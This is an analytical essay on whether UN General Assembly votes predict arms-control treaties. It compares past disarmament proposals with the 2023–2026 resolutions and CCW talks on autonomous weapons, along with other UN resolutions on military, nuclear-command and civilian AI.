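The advice about no votes holds up best. None of the six powers voted against the resolutions in three of the four cases that produced treaties, and the same was true in three of the eight that failed. The exception among the treaties is the nuclear ban, whose supporters never needed the powers' support. However, a power that abstains hasn't necessarily agreed to a treaty. None of the powers voted against the promise not to use nuclear weapons on states that don't have them, but most abstained, and governments have discussed that proposal since the 1970s without writing a treaty.

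Changes in support over time are a weaker guide. Eleven of the proposals have both earlier and later vote counts. Support rose for two of the five that became treaties (the test ban and the arms trade) and for two of the six that did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Among the other three treaties, support was flat for non-proliferation and fell for landmines and the nuclear ban as their sponsors asked for more.

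The proposal for a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons shows most clearly why a trend in votes is an unreliable predictor. Malaysia first put it to the Assembly in 1996, and the plenary adopted it by 115-22-32. According to Johnson, its supporters meant to bring it back every year and expected it to gather votes "until the momentum is unstoppable". By 2021 the vote was 143-33-14 and the yes share had risen from 68 to 75 percent, but negotiations on such a convention have still not begun.

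Sponsorship by one major power is a weak predictor of a treaty. The United States sponsored the landmine resolution and Britain helped draft the first one on the arms trade, and both led to treaties, but Russia's no-first-placement text and India's text on banning nuclear use have not. Sponsorship by rivals is a stronger sign. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward the same text on the seabed and on biological weapons, and both quickly became treaties. Even joint sponsorship does not guarantee ratification, however. In 2009 all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT co-sponsored the test ban resolution, for the first time according to NTI, but seventeen years later the United States and China have still not ratified the treaty.

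The rule requires the most judgment when a resolution passes by consensus. Johnson thought that consensus could signal a breakthrough or merely show that no state wanted to be seen objecting. Both kinds occurred in December 1993, when the Assembly passed the test ban and fissile material resolutions without a vote. The first led to a treaty within three years, but the second never did, so an observer could not have identified the breakthrough from consensus alone.

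Johnson's own forecasts in early 1997 were nevertheless good. The article said that a special conference could probably negotiate and sign a landmine ban in less than a year, but warned that Russia and China would not take part. It was also pessimistic about fissile material. Johnson based both judgments on the negotiating forums and on what governments had declined to put to a vote. Canada had prepared a fissile material draft for the 1996 session but withdrew it because a divided vote would have damaged the consensus of 1993. A database of votes does not record that withdrawal, though it was a better indication of the treaty's prospects than most of that year's vote counts.

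### When the deal comes before the vote

The vote on biological weapons came four months after Washington and Moscow had introduced identical drafts, and the vote on the seabed came fourteen months after their joint draft. In such cases the earlier agreement explains the majority, so the majority doesn't help explain the treaty. Sceptics could say the same of the resolution on weapons in orbit. They could also say it, with some justification, of the test ban, because the nuclear powers had already changed their minds when they let the 1993 resolution through.

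This objection is right about causes, but a vote can help forecast a treaty without causing it. In 1971, though, anyone following the talks could read the two drafts in August, so the December vote added almost no information. Votes would be most useful where governments had agreed in private and the Assembly gave the first public sign of it, but none of the cases here clearly fits. In 1963, for example, the statements by Gromyko and Kennedy came before the resolution.

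An agreement between the powers can also fail to produce a treaty. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement of principles for disarmament, and the next year, as Tuzmukhamedov recounts, they submitted a joint draft of the first part of a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted its 1965 resolution on general and complete disarmament by 102-0-6, almost the same count as for its non-proliferation resolution two weeks earlier. Within three years there was a non-proliferation treaty, but governments had largely given up on the more ambitious goal of general and complete disarmament.

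Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are another example. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed the main elements of a treaty banning them, but negotiations in Geneva never produced one. In 2023 the General Assembly voted 164 to 4, with 13 abstentions, for a new resolution against their use. The United Nations reported that Russia was among the four opposed.

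### Are these really seventeen cases?

Statistical tests require independent cases, and several of these are not independent. Biological and chemical weapons shared one set of resolutions until 1971. Both space proposals have failed in the same forum over much the same disagreement. Many governments that wanted a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons settled for the nuclear ban, so the ban's success may partly explain why the convention failed.

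Merging the overlapping failures gives a rough idea of how much they distort the ratios. If "no first placement" is counted as part of the arms race in space, and the nuclear convention as part of the ban, six failures remain. The ratio then falls from 1.0 to 0.8 for large majorities, from 1.7 to 1.3 for having no opponent among the powers, and from 3.6 to 2.9 for a mandate, but the order of the three does not change. The Cold War treaties also depended on a single relationship, between Washington and Moscow, and merging rows cannot show whether their lessons still apply when China and India have to agree as well.

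"Failure" here means only that there is no treaty yet. A table from 1990 would have listed the test ban as a failure after a quarter-century of votes. The fissile material proposal could still lead to a treaty, though it has not done so in 33 years.

### Weak texts and forgotten proposals

The yes share predicts treaties poorly, probably mainly because sponsors can raise it by asking for less. In the 1996 votes on Malaysia's resolution, a paragraph endorsing the International Court of Justice's view that states must conclude disarmament negotiations won 139 votes, with 7 against and 20 abstentions. Only 110 states supported the paragraph calling for negotiations to begin in 1997. Several governments had asked Malaysia to drop the date, and Johnson reports some evidence that doing so would have won more votes, but it would also have made the text easier to ignore.

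Paragraph votes can partly correct for this. In 1996 the Assembly voted separately on whether the main task in Geneva was to conclude an agreement against an arms race in space. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, records the result as 116-1-45, with the United States opposed. The yes share was 72 percent, far below the 99 percent that the whole resolution received in 2018. If the table used the paragraph vote instead, the ratio for large majorities would rise from 1.0 to 1.25. Using paragraph votes in every row would be fairer, but states seldom ask for a separate vote on the most important paragraph.

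The table also includes too many successes, because treaties have secretariats and official histories, while a proposal that died after two sessions appears only in old meeting records. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) point out in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* that the usual databases cover failed drafts unevenly, which makes the problem worse.

Adding the forgotten failures would probably not make large majorities a better predictor of treaties. If there were ten more failures, all with yes shares above 90 percent and none with a mandate, the ratio for large majorities would fall from 1.0 to 0.7, and the ratio for mandates would double to 7.3. If some of the forgotten proposals did have mandates, the ratio for mandates would drop quickly, as the Middle East conference shows.

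One success is missing from the table: the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which no earlier resolution had requested.

Even a withdrawn draft can be a first step toward treaty negotiations. In 2011 Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed a resolution called "Taking forward multilateral disarmament negotiations". NTI reports that they withdrew it near the end of the session, once it was clear that it would not pass without amendments. Five years later Austria and Mexico helped draft a resolution with nearly the same title, and that resolution launched the negotiations on the nuclear ban.

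## What do the votes on autonomous weapons predict?

The General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, too late to include the subject among the seventeen proposals. It has voted on them every year since, with 90 to 93 percent in favour each time. Judging by the earlier cases, a majority of that size barely helps predict whether a treaty will follow. It matters more that the talks take place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any member can block a decision, and that the United States and Russia both oppose binding rules there. A treaty by 2030 is possible, but it would probably come from another forum and almost certainly would not include those two countries.

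### The weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In September 2026, government experts narrowed this definition to exclude weapons for which the person planning an attack decides the specific target and the moment to strike, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The narrower definition therefore covers a drone that searches a valley and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank, but not a missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank, even if the missile steers itself.

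The essential part of an autonomous weapon is software, which a country can add to drones that dozens of states already build or buy. Any list of states able to make these weapons is therefore partly arbitrary. The nine used below all have large arms industries and build advanced drones or guided weapons: the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye, South Korea, Britain and France.

### Four resolutions

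Austria has led the drafting each year, and the request has become stronger each time.

| Year | Main request | Committee vote | Yes share in committee | Plenary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views | 164-5-8 | 93 percent | 152-4-11 |
| 2024 | States should hold informal consultations in New York | 161-3-13 | 91 percent | 166-3-15 |
| 2025 | CCW members should complete the elements of an instrument | 156-5-8 | 92 percent | 164-6-7 |
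| 2026 | CCW members should move on to negotiating an instrument | 163-5-9 | 92 percent | – |

Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, pointed out at the time that yes votes in the plenary rose by fourteen between 2023 and 2024. In committee, they fell by three. The plenary voted on 22 December in 2023, when many delegates had already left, and on 2 December in 2024, so the apparent growth in support was due to higher attendance. The 2026 count is from the committee, so it should be compared with the committee's 156 yes votes in 2025, not the plenary's 164.

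None of the four texts is a negotiating mandate. The 2024 resolution arranged a meeting, as the 2016 resolution on the nuclear ban had done, but governments only exchanged views when they met for two days in May 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, called on the CCW's members to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". It also put the subject on the following year's agenda. In 2026 the committee called for negotiations, but still left it to the CCW's members to start them.

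With landmines and nuclear weapons, the share of yes votes fell when the sponsors asked for something more serious, but with autonomous weapons it has hardly moved. This is probably because the sponsors sent their stronger request to the CCW, where any government can block negotiations. A government that doesn't want a treaty can vote for negotiations there and rely on Russia to block them, or block them itself.

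### How nine capable states voted

The first three columns show plenary votes, and the last shows the committee vote of 29 October 2026.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | no | no |
| Russia | no | no | no | no |
| China | abstained | abstained | abstained | abstained |
| India | no | abstained | yes or absent | not against |
| Israel | abstained | abstained | no | no |
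| Türkiye | abstained | abstained | abstained | not against |
| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | not against |
| Britain | yes | yes | yes | not against |
| France | yes | yes | yes | not against |

"Not against" means that the state was not one of the five that voted no in 2026 (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea). 日本時事新聞 names China as an abstainer but does not name the other eight.

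The United States switched its vote from yes to no in 2025, in a session when it also voted against many texts unrelated to autonomous weapons. Its position on a treaty had changed much less than its vote. President Biden's government voted yes twice but opposed new binding rules and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. President Trump's government votes no and also wants a voluntary document. So a later president's return to voting yes would not be a sign that the United States would accept a treaty.

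When the United States voted no on autonomous weapons in 2026, it gave reasons that concern the weapon itself, which it had not done for its vote on small arms that month. In a working paper dated 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that governments can revise a nonbinding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

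Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that the resolution would undermine the experts' work in the CCW. It has since also opposed stronger language in the CCW, so the forum was never its only objection. At the November 2026 conference it argued that existing international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, already covers autonomous weapons. According to JURIST, it also cited an earlier paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

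India gave much the same reason as Russia for voting no in 2023, but then moved in the opposite direction, abstaining in 2024. In 2025 the sponsors directed their request to the CCW, the forum India prefers, and India neither opposed the text nor abstained. That makes India's objection about the forum more credible than Russia's, though India has long considered a binding treaty premature.

China is the hardest to predict. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Its definition requires, for example, that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts. China could therefore join a treaty that used its definition and give up almost nothing. It also abstained for years on the Arms Trade Treaty before joining, which is a reason not to treat its four abstentions on autonomous weapons as a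 refusal.

Israel and Türkiye, which both export armed drones, have preferred to keep the subject in the CCW. Nearly all European governments vote yes, but they do not share a single position. Britain has long maintained that existing law is enough. France and Germany have proposed that states rule out weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want a treaty with a deadline. Poland, which borders both Russia and Belarus, abstained in the 2025 plenary, according to the United Nations.

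Sponsor lists collected by computer along with these votes may contain errors. The library record for the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution lists Russia and China as additional sponsors, although Russia voted against the text and China abstained. The cataloguer probably copied the names from another resolution.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so the experts could draft rules without deciding whether to make them binding. The mandate ran for three years, longer than any of the group's earlier mandates, according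 to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The Dutch ambassador chaired the talks and revised a "rolling text" after each round.

The members had hoped for a result by the end of 2025. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The CCW has 128 parties, and the AFP news agency called the result a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

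Besides the definition, the text lists measures that states should take to comply with humanitarian law. They should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and people always remain responsible for an attack. States should limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

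All of this is compatible with what the United States and Russia already say about their own forces, which helps explain why both accepted it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained in a working paper that the experts had only restated general legal principles without agreeing on any specific prohibition. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and another on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the second ban had wide support among the experts but the final text omitted it.

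Support for negotiating had grown in the meantime. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states saying the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and they repeated it that November in a paper to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025). By the summer of 2026 more than 70 states had said so, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty. American and Russian delegates then weakened the text these states had endorsed by deleting or diluting parts of it in the last round.

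### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the experts' text. In a video message, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The delegates had three proposals to consider. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had drafted a compromise in October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

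| Proposal | Result of the talks | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

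The final decision combines Schialer's deadline with the American figure for meeting days. It leaves the main dispute, whether the result will be binding, to the experts, who are to make a recommendation in 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording through the last night of the talks. Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, but its account of the drafts is detailed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening other delegations had disputed all its operative parts. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements.

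At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

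The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both views are defensible. The experts previously had three years to collect elements for a document, and now they have two years to write the document itself. But they must agree on it by consensus, and the members must then agree by consensus to make it binding, so Russia and the United States can each block agreement at either stage.

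On 29 October, the committee voted 163-5-9 for negotiations. The two governments that weakened the mandate three weeks later, in November, were both among the five that had voted no. The list of opponents was a much better guide to the conference than the text's 92 percent support.

### How many states want a treaty?

Estimates range from seven to 163, depending on what a government had to do to be counted.

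| What the government did by November 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Voted for the resolution in committee | 163 |
| Signalled support for a treaty at some point | 130 |
| Supported a binding instrument, or was open to one, at the review conference | 98 |
| Called the experts' text a basis for negotiations | more than 70 |
| Supported a one-year deadline for a protocol | about 12 |
| Proposed that deadline | 7 |

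*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) takes its figure of 130 from Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The 98 is the campaign's own count halfway through the conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is somewhat stronger than JURIST's description, which says the 98 supported negotiating such an instrument or were open to it. A government that is open to negotiating may still reject the resulting treaty, as India and the United States did with landmines.

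The rows do not cover exactly the same countries, since not every member of the Assembly belongs to the CCW, but the numbers still fall steeply as the request becomes more specific. The rows near the bottom are the most useful for forecasting, because Canada needed only a few dozen committed governments to begin the landmine talks. A group of about seventy would be enough to negotiate a treaty, but nobody has yet asked these seventy whether they would negotiate one without the United States.

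### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

The CCW has already produced one ban of the kind campaigners want. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. It is the best evidence that negotiating by consensus can work for a new weapon.

But blinding lasers were easy to give up. Few countries had them, they did little that a rifle or an ordinary laser sight could not, and the United States changed its own policy in 1995. Autonomous weapons would be much harder to give up. Armies already use them, and reports from Ukraine link them to civilian deaths. They are also valuable because a drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

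Landmines and cluster munitions are closer precedents. In both cases, talks in the CCW failed, one government invited others to negotiate outside it within months, and a treaty followed within about a year and a half.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have had two such failures, at the review conferences of December 2021 and November 2026. After the first, they stayed in the CCW and began the series of Assembly resolutions two years later. By early December 2026 no government had offered to host talks outside the CCW, which is the strongest reason to doubt that supporters will follow the landmine precedent soon.

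Supporters of strong rules can also use the veto in the CCW, as they did over cluster munitions. After willing states adopted their own convention in 2008, the CCW's members kept negotiating a weaker protocol that the United States supported and Russia and China could have accepted. In 2011 about fifty governments rejected it because it would have permitted many of the weapons that the convention prohibits. If Russia and the United States ever accept a binding text on autonomous weapons, it may be so weak that Austria or Mexico refuses it.

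### Should supporters leave the CCW?

Løvold argues that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, called the November decision an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The main argument for leaving is that rules are easier to agree on before armies have widely adopted a weapon, as they were with blinding lasers. The experts will not report until late 2028, and by then armies will have bought many more autonomous weapons, trained soldiers to use them and acquired reasons to keep them.

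A treaty might also shame countries that never join it into avoiding certain practices, as the landmine treaty did for years. The most important of these practices would be attacking people whom no human has chosen as targets. Members could also refuse to buy or sell weapons that break the rules, so exporters outside the treaty would have to offer them weapons that comply.

The argument against leaving is clearest in Japan, which has dangerous neighbours. 日本時事新聞 points out that Russia, North Korea and the United States opposed the October resolution and China abstained. If they stayed out of a protocol, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not those around it. Japan's government wrote in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part. The five countries that left the landmine treaty did so largely because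 it restricted them but not a dangerous neighbour. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also lose members in the next crisis, or the countries most likely to fight might never join.

Compliance would also be harder to check than it was for landmines. Observers can count mines in a warehouse and watch an army destroy them, but whether a drone needs human approval before it attacks depends on its software, which a government could change overnight. The blinding laser protocol has no inspections, but its members had little incentive to cheat. Among the proposed rules, a ban on weapons that attack people would be easier to check than a requirement for adequate human judgment, because investigators could examine a recovered drone and establish what it was built to recognise.

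Moving the talks out of the CCW would make little difference to whether the United States and Russia join a treaty, since both refuse binding rules inside it as well. But supporters might lose Britain, France, India, South Korea and Türkiye, which all make advanced weapons but have not rejected every kind of limit. Britain and France joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties without the United States, so they do not automatically stay out when it does. They stayed out of the nuclear ban because they rely on nuclear weapons. How much they come to rely on autonomous drones over the next few years may therefore matter more to a treaty's value than whether the talks stay in the CCW.

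Supporters could ask the General Assembly to call a treaty conference while the experts continue their work in Geneva. In 2016, 113 yes votes were enough to call one for the nuclear ban. Some of the 163 states that voted yes on autonomous weapons would abstain on a resolution that the United States and Russia could not block, but more than fifty would have to drop out before support fell below 113.

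### Chances by the end of 2030

The estimates below are judgments about the separate steps and are not based on the 92 percent yes share. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

**A binding protocol in the CCW has about a 5 percent chance.** The experts must first agree on a full text, which has perhaps a 60 percent chance because they managed a partial one in 2026. The United States must then agree to make it binding. A new president takes office in January 2029, in time for two more annual meetings, but Biden's government also opposed a binding treaty, so 20 percent seems generous. If the United States did agree, Russia might too, to avoid standing nearly alone, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess for that. Finally, no other member can object, including those that find the text too weak, and the estimate for that is 75 percent.

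0.60 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.036, or about 4 percent

The convention's history gives a higher figure. Its members last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on explosives left behind after wars. With the small-sample correction used earlier, no new protocol in 23 years suggests a chance of (0 + 1) / (23 + 2), or 4 percent, in any one year, and about 15 percent over four years. But that calculation does not account for what Russia and the United States did in November 2026, so the final estimate stays close to the first one.

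The chance of **a treaty adopted by majority in another forum** is about 20 percent. Supporters could leave the CCW before the experts report in late 2028, but most governments will probably want to see the result first. A 10 percent chance that they leave early, and a 75 percent chance that they then finish a treaty by 2030, gives 7.5 percent. If they wait (90 percent), the CCW will probably still be blocked (90 percent), supporters might then start their own talks by the end of 2029 (30 percent), and those talks might produce a treaty in the short time left (50 percent), which adds about 12 percent.

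0.90 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.12, or about 12 percent

The two paths add up to just under 20 percent. The 30 percent is the least certain number. If it were 10 percent, the total would be 12 percent, and at 50 percent it would be 28 percent. The chance of finishing in time is easier to defend because the nuclear ban and the landmine treaty each took less than a year to negotiate, though the Arms Trade Treaty, which required consensus, took more than three.

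The chance that a treaty will bind the United States, Russia and China within four years is about half of 1 percent. All three would have to ratify it, and it would have to be in force. A treaty adopted by majority vote has almost no chance of this. A CCW protocol has a little more, but even the laser protocol, which all three accepted, took nearly three years to enter into force, and the United States did not join until 2009. If a protocol were adopted, the chance that all three would be bound by 2030 is perhaps 5 percent. Multiplying that by the 5 percent chance of a protocol gives a quarter of 1 percent. The rest of the estimate allows for a separate agreement among the three, which they could in principle conclude outside the CCW and the Assembly.

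Published predictions about these talks usually use words rather than percentages. In October 2026 Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures, a decision rule that gave each of them a veto, and an extension without a firm deadline. They got the veto and kept voluntary measures possible. They were less successful on the deadline, because the experts must report in 2028, although the members do not have to act on the report. Løvold based the forecast on the two governments' stated positions and their behavior in earlier rounds, and did not need the Assembly's majority to make it. Guterres's 2023 call for a binding treaty by 2026 was a goal, and would have been wrong as a prediction.

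The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and from 30 August to 3 September. If a government invited others to separate talks and set a date for finishing them, the outlook would change far more than if the resolution gained another ten or twenty yes votes in New York. If a government did this in 2027 and about seventy states accepted, the chance of a majority treaty by 2030 would rise from 20 percent to about 75 percent.

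## What do the votes on other AI resolutions predict?

Autonomous weapons are the only use of AI for which General Assembly resolutions have pointed towards a treaty. The Assembly's other AI resolutions call on governments to exchange views on military AI, keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, or spread the benefits of civilian AI. None requests a treaty or mandates negotiations, so they are at an earlier stage than any of the seventeen proposals compared above. The votes still give some idea of what the leading AI states might accept. So far, a narrow understanding between the United States and China looks more likely than a global treaty.

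The table lists the main texts. Military subjects go to the First Committee, while the November 2026 draft went to the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions.

| Subject and date | Lead sponsor | Vote | Yes share | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI for development, March 2024 plenary | United States | without a vote | none | sponsored it |
| AI skills in developing countries, July 2024 plenary | China | without a vote | none | supported it |
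| Military AI, November 2024 committee | Netherlands and South Korea | 165-2-6 | 95 percent | yes |
| Scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 plenary | Costa Rica and Spain | without a vote | none | did not ask for a vote |
| Military AI, December 2025 plenary | Netherlands and South Korea | 167-5-5 | 94 percent | no |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 plenary | Mexico and five others | 118-9-44 | 69 percent | no |
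| AI for development, November 2026 committee | Russia | 79-57-47 | 43 percent | no |

### Military AI

Armies use AI for much more than autonomous weapons. Software can pick out possible targets for an officer to approve or recommend a plan to a commander. The Netherlands and South Korea led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on these uses, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The draft had 22 original sponsors, including the United States. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

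The 2025 text mainly added a three-day meeting in Geneva, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors wanted to move step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the text by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

The United States withdrew its support over this modest request, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The US delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would reject all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI, but welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN. The objection was mainly to the UN as a forum, so it would apply to almost any UN text on AI, however mild. It makes American membership of a UN treaty on AI very unlikely while this administration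 is in office, but it is weak evidence of what the United States might accept outside the UN.

Russia complained that the resolution promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on "responsible use" of AI, a concept it said was absent from international humanitarian law. It also argued that the text exaggerated the risks, because AI can make weapons less prone to error. Russia suggested discussing the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission instead, at no extra cost.

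Governments that voted yes also disagreed. Mexico objected that the sponsors had decided in advance what "responsible" meant and had resisted clear references to human control. Egypt wanted stronger wording on human control and less emphasis on the opportunities of military AI. India abstained on two paragraphs about human rights law, which it does not accept as a source of obligations in armed conflict. The 94 percent that voted yes therefore includes both governments that want firm rules and others that are content with further discussion.

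The Geneva meeting took place in June 2026. Its mandate, as UNODA quotes it, was to share perspectives on subjects including "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps". Klare reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that the United States did not attend. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful.

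Since 2023 a group of governments has also held summits on responsible military AI outside the UN. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed a list of recommendations, which included a call to assess the risks in more detail (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two months earlier 167 states had voted yes at the UN, so the gap between voting and signing was wide even for a nonbinding document. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026) describes many of the international talks on AI as still "at the exploratory stage", where governments agree on terms and list their concerns.

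### AI in nuclear command systems

In autumn 2025, Mexico and five other states proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. These systems include the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, and the networks leaders use to receive advice and order a launch. The resolution expressed concern that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025).

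The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The yes share, 69 percent, was almost the same as for the 2016 resolution that started talks on the nuclear ban. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted yes, whereas North Korea had supported the nuclear ban talks in committee in 2016. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

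Some of these governments had already promised much of what the resolution demanded. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The resolution went further than these promises. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over entire command systems. These include sensors and communications, where a military may want software to work faster than people can. The 2022 promise was broader than Biden and Xi's, but it let the three governments decide for themselves which actions were critical.

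The resolution's sponsors and wording probably also put off the nuclear-armed states. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, all parties to the nuclear ban treaty. A nuclear-armed government could easily see the text as part of the campaign for that treaty. It might also worry that accepting the demand would invite questions about the secret workings of its command system. Reaching Critical Will lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. These four states rarely take the same side in the First Committee on other subjects, such as space weapons.

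Countries under American nuclear protection were less hostile to this resolution than to the 2016 one on negotiating a nuclear ban, which most NATO members voted against. The United States, Britain and France were the only NATO members to vote no this time. Most of the others probably abstained, as Japan did. Abstaining let them avoid both criticising an ally's command system and casting a vote against human control of nuclear weapons that would have been hard to explain at home.

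Supporters of this resolution cannot follow the route that produced the nuclear ban. States without nuclear weapons could agree among themselves not to host them or help others with them, but they have no nuclear command systems to keep under human control. Any useful agreement would have to include the nuclear-armed states, which are more likely to accept wording they wrote themselves. In 1963 the superpowers reached an understanding on orbiting weapons before the Assembly recorded it. If the United States and China submitted Biden and Xi's promise to the Assembly as a resolution, it would be much better evidence of a coming agreement than the 2025 resolution, whatever the vote count.

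### Consensus on civilian AI

The Assembly worked by consensus on civilian AI for about a year and a half. It adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, as China News Service reported. The US-led text promoted safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build their own AI skills. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel to assess the risks and effects of AI, along with an annual global dialogue on how to govern it.

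The two leading AI states could support these texts because neither had to give anything up. The American resolution did not cover military uses, and none of the three limited what a government or company could build. As with space weapons in 2022 and 2024, consensus showed only that the states with the relevant capabilities could tolerate the wording.

In 2025 the Assembly created the panel by consensus, with no state asking for a vote. Less than six months later, in February 2026, it appointed the panel's forty members by 117-2-2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no. The earlier consensus did not mean that the United States accepted a UN role in governing AI.

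### The divided vote of November 2026

The Second Committee's vote on Russia's draft was the closest so far on an AI resolution. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states that took part voted yes.

The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and its use in development. It also dealt with support for the new panel and dialogue. RIA Novosti reports that the draft called on states not to let a few governments and corporations monopolise AI. Apart from that last point, it covered much the same topics as the earlier resolutions that passed without a vote.

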